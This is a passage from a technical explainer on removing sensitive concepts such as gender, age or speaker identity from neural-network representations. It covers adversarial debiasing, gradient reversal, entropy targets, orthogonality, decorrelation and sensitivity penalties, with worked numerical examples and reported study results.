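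p = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.

The adversary is right and fairly confident, so its loss is low: −ln 0.88 = 0.13. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score is p minus the label, or −0.12. Multiplying by the adversary's weights gives the gradient on the activations:

−0.12 × (0, 2) = (0, −0.24).

Ordinary gradient descent subtracts the gradient. With a step size of 1, it would raise the second activation to 1.24 and make the concept easier to predict. Reversal with λ = 1 changes the gradient to (0, 0.24), so descent lowers the second activation to 0.76. This moves it towards the adversary's decision boundary, which lies where the second activation is 0 and p is 0.5. At the new activations, p is 0.82 and the adversary's loss has risen to 0.20. (In a real network, the encoder's weights change and the activations move as a result, usually by much less.)

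The adversary learns in the same step. The gradient on its weights is −0.12 × (1, 1), so its weights become (0.12, 2.12), and its probability on the new activations recovers to 0.85. It now also has a small weight on the first activation, so the encoder will receive a gradient there too in the next step.

Now give the adversary weights of (0, 10). The score is 10, p is 0.99995, and the gradient on the activations is

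−0.000045 × (0, 10) = (0, −0.00045).

This is about 500 times smaller than before, although the adversary's weights are five times larger. When the adversary is almost certain of the right answer, the encoder receives almost no signal to change.

### What the adversary's loss measures

The *mutual information* I(h; A) is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about the concept A. It equals H(A) − H(A | h), where H(A) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at h and H(A | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No classifier can have an expected cross-entropy below H(A | h), so

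I(h; A) ≥ H(A) − L_adv.

With two groups of equal size, H(A) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the adversary's loss on new examples is 0.40, h carries at least 0.29 nats of information about the concept, out of a possible 0.69. It may carry more, since a better adversary might reach a lower loss.

The bound is exact only for the best possible adversary. When the two groups are the same size, this adversary outputs p₁(h)/(p₁(h) + p₀(h)), where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of h in the two groups. *FairITR* substitutes this formula into the training objective and obtains a constant plus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Against this adversary, the encoder therefore does best on the concept term by giving h the same distribution in both groups, which is marginal invariance. If the adversary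 also receives the main-task label Y, the target becomes class-conditional invariance, and H(A | Y) − L_adv is a lower bound on I(h; A | Y).

Real adversaries are weaker than this ideal. Suppose h is a single number, equal to 0 for every woman and to +1 or −1, equally often, for men. The absolute value of h identifies the group perfectly, but a linear adversary cannot identify it, because a positive weight improves its predictions for half of the men and worsens them equally for the other half. Its loss is lowest when its weight is zero and it predicts 50% for everyone. The estimated information is then zero, and so is the gradient that the encoder receives from the adversary. Yet a task classifier that labels everyone with h above 0.5 positive would select half of the men and none of the women.

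The encoder therefore pushes down a lower bound, which can fall either because h contains less information or because the adversary has become worse at finding it. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) shows that an adversary's estimate reaches the intended bound on the information only as the adversary approaches its global optimum. The information-theoretic guarantee in *RESFL* (2025), a method for training one model across many devices without pooling their data, similarly requires an adversary that can represent any function and has reached its optimum. Neither condition is realistic for a small network trained against an encoder that keeps changing, which helps explain why Elazar and Goldberg's new probes succeeded where their adversary had dropped to chance.

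### Choosing the adversary

A linear adversary takes little compute, and with h fixed, its loss has no local minima where training could get stuck short of the best solution. However, the best linear adversary does no better than chance exactly when every group has the same average h. This makes h uncorrelated with the concept but does not guarantee that h is independent of it.

A deeper adversary can find more information about the concept, but it needs more data and is harder to keep near its optimum. If the aim is equal decisions, the layers after h are a useful guide to how deep the adversary should be. It should be able to copy any decision rule the task classifier could learn and then estimate how common each decision is in each group, which takes at least one more layer than the task classifier has. For domain adaptation, Ganin and Lempitsky suggest an even larger adversary, with two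 copies of the label predictor followed by a small network that detects when they disagree. If the aim is privacy, the adversary should be as flexible as the classifiers an attacker could train.

Many applied studies use small adversaries. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* puts a linear three-way adversary on a layer of eight units. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia detector with an adversary that predicts sex. This adversary has one hidden layer of 128 units and takes the averaged output of the last convolutional block as input. The training batches contain equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. Sex and diagnosis are therefore independent within a batch, so removing information about sex need not conflict with predicting the diagnosis.

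The form of the concept determines the adversary's output:

- For a concept with several categories, the adversary outputs one probability per category. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, use eight categories, for the groups that hateful posts target, and attach the adversary to a language model's summary vector by gradient reversal.
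- For a continuous concept such as age, the adversary can predict a number and minimize its squared error. It then learns only the average age for each h. If one value of h means "close to 50" and another means "anywhere from 20 to 80", the average is 50 for both and the adversary finds nothing. Dividing age into bands avoids this but puts no pressure on differences within a band.
- For several concepts, one can add an adversary for each. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* does this for a model that uses blood tests and vital signs, subtracting the loss of every adversary with the same weight λ. Separate adversaries can miss a combination, since h may reveal nothing about sex or ethnicity alone and still single out women of one ethnicity. A single adversary with one category per combination covers that case, as long as each combination has enough people.

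Some adversaries estimate dependence directly, so they suit continuous concepts better. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) compares ordinary adversaries with two of this kind, applying each to either the representation or the prediction. One estimates mutual information, and the other estimates the *maximal correlation*, which is the highest correlation between any function of h and any function of the concept. The maximal correlation is zero only when h and the concept are independent. These estimates also depend on how good the adversary is. Lin and colleagues warn that neural estimates of mutual information are sensitive to the network's capacity, the batch size and the optimization.

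### Maximum error or maximum uncertainty

Maximizing the adversary's error is an odd target, because if the adversary is always wrong about a two-group concept, swapping its answers recovers the concept perfectly. In the hand-worked example, reversal keeps pushing the second activation down after it crosses the decision boundary. If the activation falls to −1, the adversary gives the right answer a probability of only 0.12, and reversal pushes harder than before. Training recovers only when the adversary learns the new arrangement.

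*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) proposes training the encoder to make the adversary give every group the same probability, instead of maximizing the adversary's loss. The encoder can maximize the entropy of the adversary's output, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, or minimize the cross-entropy between that output and a 50% target. The table shows how far each rule moves the second activation, for a concept label of 1 and a step size of 1.

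| Second activation and adversary's weights | Reversal (λ = 1) | Maximize entropy | 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with weights (0, 2) | −0.24 | −0.42 | −0.76 |
| 1, with weights (0, 10) | −0.00045 | −0.0045 | −5.0 |
| −1, with weights (0, 2) | −1.76 | +0.42 | +0.76 |

Both uncertainty rules bring the activation back after it crosses the boundary. Only the 50% target still gives a strong signal when the adversary is very confident. The 50% target's step of −5 would overshoot badly here, though real learning rates are far smaller.

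In *SISER*, Choi, Kang and Kim (2026) compared gradient reversal with entropy maximization on emotion recognition, where the concept to remove is the speaker's identity. Their data contain 5,531 utterances by ten actors, and they tested each model on an actor absent from its training data. They used wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, as the encoder and a full speaker-recognition network as the adversary. Accuracy, averaged over the four emotions, was 56.5% without an adversary, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with entropy maximization.

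This favours entropy for recognizing emotion in new speakers, but it does not show that entropy removed more of the speaker's identity. The comparison measured only emotion accuracy, and reversal might have done better with a different adversarial weight. Choi and colleagues also credit the large adversary with a gain of six to seven points over a shallow one. That comparison used only one of the ten data splits, and some of the reported gains do not match the accuracies beside them.

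An equal-probability target also assumes that the groups are the same size. If 80% of the examples are men, a good adversary that gets no information about gender from h predicts an 80% probability of "man" for every example. Training would keep pushing the encoder to lower that figure to 50%, even though there is no gender information left to remove. Balancing the batches fixes this, as does setting the target to each group's actual share of the examples.

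### Removing gender from photographs

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied an adversarial loss to two networks that label photographs of people. One learned to recognize objects from 22,826 images in the COCO collection, and the other learned to recognize activities from 24,301 images in imSitu.

The researchers measured the problem by training a classifier, which they call an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in the photograph. *Dataset leakage* is the attacker's accuracy when given the correct labels, and *model leakage* is its accuracy when given the network's outputs. Unlike leakage as defined earlier, these figures include the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% because the researchers tested on equal numbers of men and women.

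Even a harmless model leaks some information about gender, since some objects appear more often with one gender. To estimate how much a model would leak if it made the same amount of error at random, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until their F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, matched the network's. *Bias amplification* is model leakage minus dataset leakage at that F1. On COCO, the attacker guessed gender correctly 67.7% of the time from the correct labels, 60.5% after the flips and 70.5% from the network's outputs, so the amplification was 9.9 points.

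Balancing the data did not help. After Wang and colleagues removed images until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women, the attacker scored 53.2% using the correct labels but still scored 63.2% using the outputs of a network trained on those images. They suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, children appear more often with women, and if children also often appear in cooking scenes, a network may associate them with cooking.

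They then tried adversaries at three points in a 50-layer image network: the image itself, the fourth block of convolutional layers, and the fifth, which is the last. Before adversarial training, they trained the task classifier until it stopped improving and also trained the adversary, so that its gradients would be useful from the beginning. Each batch for the adversary had equal numbers of men and women. For the image version, another network produced a mask that hid parts of the photograph.

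| | COCO: model leakage / amplification / F1 | imSitu: model leakage / amplification / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 70.5 / 9.9 / 53.8 | 76.9 / 20.5 / 40.1 |
| Adversary on the image | 68.5 / 8.0 / 52.8 | 71.3 / 15.5 / 36.9 |
| Adversary on the fourth block | 66.7 / 6.5 / 51.1 | 72.4 / 16.2 / 38.4 |
| Adversary on the fifth block | 64.9 / 4.6 / 52.5 | 62.7 / 6.6 / 37.9 |
| Black boxes over people | 64.0 / 5.3 / 41.8 | 63.1 / 10.1 / 22.8 |

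The adversary on the last block did best, lowering F1 by 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu. Covering people with black boxes reduced leakage by a similar amount, but the network lost much of its accuracy. The masks in the image version show what the adversary had been using. They often hid only the face, sometimes clothing or the whole person, and usually left objects such as a frisbee or a bench visible.

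Wang and colleagues report cutting bias amplification by 53% on COCO and 67% on imSitu. The attacker's advantage over chance fell less, by 27% on COCO (from 20.5 points to 14.9) and 53% on imSitu.

The attacker also used only the network's final outputs, so the results do not measure how much gender information a probe could still recover from the fifth block. The attacker's design made a small difference. On the original COCO network, a one-layer attacker reached 68.8% and a two-layer attacker reached 71.0%. The researchers therefore call their figures a lower bound on the true leakage.

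### The hidden layer or the output

*FairITR* assigns treatments, such as medical procedures or marketing emails, and requires all groups to receive a given treatment equally often. A linear adversary takes as input the last hidden layer, which has 32 or 64 units. The output layer is far smaller, with one fewer unit than there are treatments. Training alternates between the adversary and the main network, each with its own optimizer.

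With two treatments, the output is a single number that determines the decision, so hiding a group in the output means changing the decision score. Hiding it in the larger hidden layer instead is meant to avoid this. Marginal invariance in the hidden layer also extends to any output layer, as explained earlier.

Although the hidden layer h has more room than the output, requiring independence there cannot in principle allow a better treatment rule. The output is a function of h, so independence at h implies independence at the output, but the reverse does not hold, which makes the requirement at h stricter. Any advantage must therefore come from easier training. The experiments do not compare the two positions, and on the Dutch census data in the previous section, constraining the final scores preserved more accuracy than constraining h. Constraining h is the right choice when other people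 will receive h or build new classifiers on it.

*FairITR* makes treatment decisions much more equal across groups. It measures disparity as the total variation distance between the groups' treatment assignments. In a marketing trial with 64,000 customers, the disparity was 0.05, compared with 0.50 for an earlier method with no fairness term. In a stroke trial with 19,435 patients, where the groups were patients from richer and poorer countries, it was 0.04 compared with 0.22. Average outcomes were less than 1% lower than with the same network without either fairness component.

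*FairITR* also penalizes the covariance between the output and the group, in case adversarial training fails. Removing either this penalty or the adversary increased the disparity, so both helped reduce it. The theoretical guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, which a linear one generally is not. The hidden layer could still encode the group even if treatment rates are equal.

### When the diagnosis is the concept

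Medical models usually keep the information needed for diagnosis and hide something else, such as the speaker's identity. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) describes an encoder that combines a voice-identity vector with measurements of prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. One branch of the network predicts the prosodic features relevant to cognitive assessment, and the adversary is a speaker classifier behind a gradient reversal layer. The system also adds noise to the dimensions that identify the speaker while protecting those that help with diagnosis.

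*ClaritySpeech* (2025) has the opposite aim, which is to prevent someone with a recording of a person's speech from finding out whether that person has dementia. The system transcribes the recording, rewrites the text to remove signs of dementia while keeping its meaning, and synthesizes new speech in the person's voice. It does not use an adversarial loss on a hidden layer. Rewriting the words suits this concept because dementia affects phrasing as well as the sound of the voice. In tests, the system lowered the mean F1 of dementia detectors by 16% on the ADReSS dataset and 10% on ADReSSo, while keeping 50% speaker similarity. The word error rate of automatic transcription fell from 0.73 to 0.08 on one dataset and 0.15 on the other.

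An adversarial version would swap the dementia detector's labels, making speaker identity the main task and dementia the concept to remove. But if h identifies the speaker, anyone with that person's medical record can look up the diagnosis, whatever the encoder has removed. The adversary could take the same shortcut in training by recognizing the speakers and memorizing who has dementia. The encoder would then learn to hide those speakers' identities instead of the signs of dementia. The adversary therefore has to be tested on speakers outside its training data.

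## Writing an orthogonality or decorrelation loss

An adversarial loss is only as good as the current adversary. Most orthogonality and decorrelation losses replace the adversary with a formula that computes a penalty from the activations and either the concept labels or a vector representing the concept. The encoder and task classifier both minimize L_task + λL_concept. The sign is positive because there is no adversary whose loss the encoder must increase. But each formula measures something narrower than independence, so training can leave the concept in any form the formula does not measure.

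### Inner products with gendered words

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tuned five pretrained language models to reduce the gender information in their vectors for occupation words. Models such as BERT compute a vector for each word at every layer, and that vector depends on the surrounding sentence. The researchers used a list of *attribute words*, such as "she" and "he", and a list of *target words*, such as "doctor" and "nurse". They collected sentences from news commentary: 11,023 with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a target word.

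For each attribute word a, they average its activations over all its sentences, which gives a vector v(a). For each target word with activations h, the loss adds

Σₐ (v(a)·h)².

This term is zero only when h is orthogonal to every attribute vector. Shrinking all activations to zero would also make it zero, so a second term measures the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The total loss is 0.2 times the first term plus 0.8 times the second. The second term covers only the sentences with attribute words, where gender is part of the meaning. It protects the occupation words indirectly, because all words share the same model weights.

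The researchers tried six settings, applying the penalty to the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and to either the target word alone or every word in its sentence. They measured bias with SEAT, a set of tests that check whether sentences about men and sentences about women are equally similar to sentences on other topics. A score of 0 means no measured difference. The table gives the scores on one of these tests, SEAT-6, followed by the average result on five language tasks.

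| Penalty applied to | BERT: SEAT-6 / language tasks | RoBERTa: SEAT-6 / language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 1.04 / 75.8 | 1.21 / 80.6 |
| All layers, target word | 0.68 / 74.9 | 0.51 / 68.7 |
| All layers, whole sentence | 1.13 / 69.9 | 1.27 / 68.9 |
| Last layer, target word | 1.02 / 75.2 | 1.17 / 69.3 |
| Last layer, whole sentence | 1.51 / 75.6 | 0.98 / 66.6 |
| First layer, target word | 0.88 / 75.0 | 1.15 / 68.8 |
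| First layer, whole sentence | 0.94 / 74.3 | 1.21 / 68.8 |
| All layers, target word, random word lists | 1.16 / 75.9 | 1.39 / 66.5 |

Penalizing the target word in all layers lowered SEAT-6 scores the most in both models. BERT lost less than a point on the language tasks, but RoBERTa lost 12 points. The SEAT-6 scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers also used them to tune the learning rate and the weights of the two loss terms.

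The last row is a control. Kaneko and Bollegala pooled the attribute and target words, drew both lists at random from the pool, and otherwise ran the same procedure on all layers. "Nurse" could then serve as an attribute word and "she" as a target. RoBERTa's language average fell to 66.5, lower than with the real lists, so removing gender cannot be the main cause of the damage. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa is unusually sensitive to fine-tuning. The control includes both fine-tuning and the inner-product penalty, so it cannot separate their effects.

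Random lists also produced part of the apparent reduction in bias. They did not help on SEAT-6, but on SEAT-7 they lowered RoBERTa's score from 1.34 to 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the real lists. In another test, BERT classified pairs of sentences that differed in a gendered word and an occupation. The right answer was always that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. The average probability of that answer rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with the real lists and to 85.8% with random ones. The random lists are an imperfect control because they still consist of gendered words and stereotyped occupations.

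### Content that the concept vectors share

The formula has a weakness that a small example makes clear. Suppose "she" has the vector (3, 1) and "he" has (3, −1). They differ only in the second coordinate, which is gender. The first might stand for something they have in common, such as referring to a person. An occupation word with the vector (2, 0) has no gender at all, but its loss is

(3×2 + 1×0)² + (3×2 − 1×0)² = 36 + 36 = 72.

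A word of the same length that is nothing but gender, (0, 2), has a loss of only 2² + (−2)² = 8. In general, if the two attribute vectors are c + g and c − g, the loss is

2(c·h)² + 2(g·h)²,

so it penalizes the shared content c along with the gender g. In the example, gradient descent shrinks the first coordinate of the occupation word and removes meaning that has nothing to do with gender. The only vector with zero loss is (0, 0).

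Subtracting one attribute vector from the other solves the problem. The difference is (0, 2), and its inner product with (2, 0) is zero, so the genderless word incurs no loss. Averaging the differences over many pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", reduces the influence of any one pair.

Shared content may have contributed to RoBERTa's losses in both the real and the random condition, since almost any set of words has something in common. It also affects how to interpret Kaneko and Bollegala's comparison of each occupation word with the average feminine and masculine vectors, on a scale where 1 means as similar as the gendered words themselves. Occupation words started out close to 1, which they took as evidence of strong gender associations, but a large shared component would produce the same scores.

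### Separate codes for the task and the concept

A network can also encode the concept in a separate vector. In *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) split the encoder's output into a task code and a concept code. One classifier predicts the main-task label from the task code, and another predicts the concept from the concept code. Later users receive only the task code. The researchers hoped information about the concept would collect in the concept code, leaving less in the task code.

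The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each code, and the code is a random sample from the corresponding normal distribution. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls these distributions towards fixed targets. With two dimensions, the target for the task code is centred at (1, 0) and the target for the concept code at (0, 1). If the variances are already 1, the penalty on a task code with mean μ is

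½‖μ − (1, 0)‖².

The two targets are orthogonal, but no loss term penalizes the inner product between a person's task code and the same person's concept code. Even exact orthogonality for every person would not guarantee that the task code is free of gender information. For example, if all women have the task code (1, 0) and the concept code (0, 1), while all men have (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each person's codes are orthogonal, but either code alone reveals gender.

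The method therefore includes an entropy term like the one in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, applied to the concept classifier's predictions from the task code. The full loss is

L_task + L_concept + λ_E L_entropy + λ_OD L_OD,

where L_OD is the sum of the two penalties that pull the codes towards their targets.

Sarhan and colleagues tested the method on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The main task was to tell living from non-living things, and the concept to remove was the object's class, out of ten. Task accuracy fell from 97.8% to 97.3%, and a new probe's accuracy on the ten classes fell from 23.4% to 19.1%. A probe given only whether the object was living could reach 20% by always predicting one class for living things and another for non-living things, so the method removed almost all the class information that the task does not require. The result was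 similar on CIFAR-100, where the task was to recognize 20 broad categories of five classes each. The probe's accuracy on the 100 classes fell from 30.7% to 14.5%. Identifying the right broad category 70.7% of the time and then guessing among its five classes would give 14.1%.

Orthogonality accounts for little of the method's success. Sarhan and colleagues removed parts of the loss in turn, and on four of five datasets neither the entropy term nor the orthogonal targets alone gave a noticeable improvement over training the two classifiers side by side. On CIFAR-10, the exception, orthogonal targets without the entropy term hid the concept better. They conclude that orthogonality on its own does not enforce independence. The pull towards a fixed target may also help for a reason unrelated to orthogonality, because it limits how much the codes for any two inputs can differ.

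### Orthogonal concept vectors in an image network

*Meta Orthogonalization* applies the idea to concept vectors instead of individual activations. David, Liu and Fong (2020), in *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, train linear classifiers on one intermediate layer of an image network while the network itself is learning. Each classifier's weight vector β stands for a class, such as "frisbee". Two more stand for male and female, and their difference ν is the gender direction. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between each class vector and ν:

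Σ (β·ν / (‖β‖‖ν‖))².

As written, this loss does nothing to the network. The vectors β are separate parameters, so the penalty rotates them and its gradient with respect to the network's own weights is zero. The researchers solve this by computing the penalty after one imaginary training step. For an image that contains a frisbee, with activations h and a current predicted probability p, a step of size α changes the frisbee vector to

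β′ = β + α(1 − p)h.

β′ depends on the activations h, which depend on the network's weights. If the penalty uses β′ instead of β, its gradient reaches those weights and pushes the network towards activations from which a classifier would learn an orthogonal vector.

On the COCO photographs, the average cosine between class vectors and the gender direction rose from −0.41 to 0.00, even for newly trained classifiers. Model leakage, the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' attacker, fell from 70.5% to 61.1%, compared with 64.9% when using their best adversary. The average true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.131 to 0.125, a change well within the margin of error.

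The method was less reliable on artificial data. David and colleagues pasted trucks or zebras onto photographs of ten kinds of scene and varied how often each kind was paired with a truck. When five or seven of the ten kinds always had a truck, the penalty hardly narrowed the gap in true-positive rates, but adversarial training still worked.

The researchers acknowledge that gender also remains predictable from the layer. Even when β and ν are orthogonal, the scores β·h and ν·h can be correlated. Their covariance is βᵀΣν, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and this can be nonzero when βᵀν = 0. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and the scores they produce are just the two activations. If the activations have a correlation of 0.8, so do the scores.

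### Correlation with the concept label

A decorrelation loss uses the labels directly and needs no concept vector. The simplest version sums the squared covariances between the concept A and each activation:

Σⱼ Cov(hⱼ, A)².

If a share p of the examples has the concept, each covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' averages, so the loss is zero exactly when the averages match. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation, which prevents the network from reducing the loss a hundredfold by dividing all its activations by ten.

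Activations can still reveal the concept when the group averages match. Suppose one group's activation is +2 or −2, equally often, and the other group's is +1 or −1, equally often. Both averages are zero, so the covariance between activation and group is zero. But the absolute value is always 2 in the first group and 1 in the second, so it identifies the group perfectly. Even a single threshold on the raw activation beats chance. Assigning everyone above 1.5 to the first group and everyone else to the second correctly classifies half of the first group and all of the second, or 75% overall if the groups are the same size.

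Networks use this gap. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image network to recognize birds, with a linear projection at its ninth layer that equalized the average activations for land and water backgrounds. A linear probe refitted at that layer could barely detect the background (AUROC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The two groups of images still differed in how their activations varied together. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The rectified units in such networks pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so two of them can compute an absolute value, |h| = max(h, 0) + max(−h, 0).

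Projections that guarantee linear erasure share this limit. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proves that refitting an unregularized linear classifier after any of these projections gives the same predictions.

Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, close much of the gap by bringing back an adversary. A small network φ predicts the concept from h, and the penalty is the squared correlation between its prediction and the true label:

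corr²(A, φ(h)).

The adversary maximizes this and the encoder minimizes it. In the example above, the adversary could learn φ(h) = |h|, whose correlation with the group is 1.

Their theorem states that Cov(A, φ(h)) is zero for every function φ exactly when the average of A is the same for every value of h. One direction follows at once, since a constant average leaves nothing for φ to predict. For the other, choose φ(h) = E[A | h], the average concept value at each h. Then

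Cov(A, E[A | h]) = Var(E[A | h]),

and a variance is zero only if the quantity is constant. For a concept with two groups, E[A | h] is the probability of belonging to the second group, so the condition amounts to full independence. For a continuous concept such as age, the spread can still depend on h. Like the guarantees for other adversarial losses, the theorem assumes an ideal adversary.

Correlation has an advantage over squared error when the concept is continuous, because an encoder can keep increasing the adversary's squared error by shifting its predictions, without removing any information. If the adversary predicts ages of 1,030, 1,050 and 1,070 for people aged 30, 50 and 70, its squared error is a million, but the correlation is still 1 and the predictions still reveal everyone's age. However, correlation must be computed over a batch of examples, and small batches make it noisy.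 In a batch of 32, two unrelated variables have an average squared correlation of about 0.03.

### Results on brain scans and faces

The researchers first tried to recognize HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 controls. The patients were 51 on average and the controls 45, and HIV accelerates brain ageing, so a network could use signs of age instead of signs of infection. They applied the penalty only to the controls, a form of class-conditional training, because patients' brains may age irregularly. In a second experiment, they classified gender in 1,253 photographs of faces and removed skin shade, measured on a six-point scale.

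The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, then the squared *distance correlation* between the features and the concept, which is zero only when the two are independent. For the faces, the third number is the average gap in true-positive rates between shades, in percentage points.

| | HIV (age) | Faces, VGG16 (shade) | Faces, ResNet50 (shade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 / 0.21 | 94.1 / 0.17 / 4.29 | 90.7 / 0.29 / 11.2 |
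| Network also learns to predict the concept | 74.2 / 0.47 | 94.0 / 0.28 / 4.45 | 94.0 / 0.29 / 4.15 |
| Penalty on the output's correlation with the concept | 73.2 / 0.15 | 94.3 / 0.19 / 4.11 | 94.2 / 0.29 / 4.68 |
| Correlation adversary on the features | 74.2 / 0.05 | 96.3 / 0.12 / 2.02 | 94.1 / 0.23 / 2.87 |

The HIV result is the strongest. The features depended much less on age, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Adeli and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network trained on such a small dataset overfits to signs of ageing. But a network that also learned to predict age gained just as much accuracy, so the gain did not require removing age.

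The ResNet50 results show the same pattern. The correlation adversary cut the gap between shades from 11.2 points to 2.87. But teaching the network to predict shade, which is the opposite of removal, cut the gap to 4.15 and raised accuracy about as much as the adversary did. Dependence on shade, measured by distance correlation, fell only from 0.29 to 0.23. The researchers computed this measure on the entire dataset, including the people whose images they trained on, so it may be higher for new people.

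Penalizing the correlation between the concept and the network's output is simpler than using an adversary, and it kept accuracy high. But the features of both face networks still depended on shade about as much as before, which is unsurprising because the loss constrains only the output.

### How much the output responds to the concept

If unfair or unreliable predictions are the only concern, the representation can keep the concept as long as the rest of the network ignores it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune a trained image network with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to the concept. Let u be the concept vector and s(h) the output score. Moving h a small distance ε along u changes the score by about ε∇s(h)·u, so the penalty is

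(∇s(h)·u)².

If the score is linear, s(h) = w·h + b, the gradient is w and the penalty is (w·u)². Training then makes the classifier's weights orthogonal to the concept vector but does not constrain the activations.

With several output classes, adding up their gradients before squaring can hide the network's sensitivity to the concept. If the concept raises one class's score by 1 and lowers another's by 1, the sum is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each class's score by a randomly chosen +1 or −1 for every example. The square is then either 0 or 4, and in general its average is the sum of the squared sensitivities. They can also restrict the penalty to one class. A timestamp in the corner of a photograph should not help a network recognize a tench (a fish), but similar features are useful for recognizing a digital clock.

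They tested the method on four datasets, three of which they altered by adding a misleading feature to images of one class. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, first on clean images and then on images that all contain the feature.

| Dataset and misleading feature | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, brightness | 78.8 → 78.8; 49.8 → 77.7 | 75.1 → 71.1; 46.3 → 74.2 | 78.2 → 77.6; 44.3 → 70.3 |
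| Skin lesions, hidden message in the pixels | 76.2 → 74.3; 34.9 → 57.0 | 81.8 → 78.5; 56.8 → 71.2 | 84.2 → 78.7; 62.9 → 75.6 |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 68.7 → 68.5; 43.5 → 62.6 | 66.7 → 66.5; 52.9 → 64.0 | 73.9 → 73.9; 53.2 → 70.8 |
| Hair colour, visible collar | 93.7 → 93.6; 82.8 → 92.6 | 96.8 → 95.8; 58.3 → 75.3 | 96.6 → 92.0; 58.3 → 77.6 |

Accuracy on images with the misleading feature rose by 10 to 28 points in all 12 cases. Clean accuracy fell by more than three points in four of them, perhaps because the concept vector also contained useful information. Training took about 20% longer for VGG-16.

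The researchers froze every layer up to and including the one where they had computed u, so fine-tuning did not change the representation at that layer. The method is therefore useless for privacy, because a probe on that layer recovers the concept as well as before.

The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose the score is tanh(10z), where z is the concept coordinate, and the two groups sit at z = 2 and z = −2. The curve is almost flat at both points, so the penalty is close to zero, even though the score is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Fel and colleagues compare several penalties that avoid this by making larger changes. One deletes the concept coordinate from h and measures how much the score changes. Another, called Shuffle, replaces it with the coordinate of a different example. For a linear score, all their penalties are zero under the same condition,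 w·u = 0.

### Several concepts at once

A network that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) extends the sensitivity penalty to several concepts. The method first trains a separate encoder for each concept, such as lipstick or heavy makeup in a network that classifies gender. For each photograph, concept encoder j produces a vector bⱼ and the main encoder produces h. During this stage, the classifier takes h plus a weighted sum of the concept vectors as input.

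In the second stage the classifier takes only h. The researchers remove from each bⱼ the part that points along h,

lⱼ = bⱼ − (h·bⱼ / ‖h‖²)h,

and penalize the gradient of the task loss along what remains:

Σⱼ (∇L_task·lⱼ)².

The subtraction is meant to keep the penalty from suppressing the image features. Each photograph has its own concept directions, so lipstick need not correspond to the same direction for every face.

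Using the gradient of the loss instead of the score makes the penalty depend on the network's prediction error. For a two-class classifier with linear score w·h, ∇L_task is (p − y)w, where p is the predicted probability and y the label. Each term of the penalty is then (p − y)²(w·lⱼ)². When the network assigns 99% probability to the correct label, the first factor is 0.0001. A biased network is usually confident and correct on photographs in which the shortcut agrees with the label, so they contribute almost nothing, and most of the penalty comes from the photographs it gets wrong.

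Accuracy improved on all three datasets. The hardest was a set of digits whose foreground and background colours each matched the digit 99% of the time in training. On test images without this bias, ordinary training reached 25.5%, the best earlier method 69.5% and the new method 74.6%. On faces where lipstick conflicted with the usual pattern, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 94.5%. But a measure of how much the face network exaggerated the link between makeup and gender fell only from 0.37 to 0.35. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that gender remained partly entangled with makeup. They describe the penalty as enforcing provable invariance, which is too strong a claim for a loss term with a weight of 0.01.

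### Estimating the concept vector

Losses that rely on a concept vector can only be as accurate as the vector. The standard choice is the weight vector of a linear classifier, as in Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. That vector is good for detecting the concept, but it may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

Suppose the concept c is 0 or 1, n is unrelated noise, and a layer has two activations:

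h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n.

Adding the concept changes the activations by (1, 0). The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1), 45 degrees from the direction of that change. If a network's score is h₁ + h₂, its gradient is (1, 1), and adding the concept raises the score by 1. But the inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, so a sensitivity penalty based on the classifier is zero too. The same penalty would be positive for a score of h₂ alone, even though h₂ does not depend on the concept.

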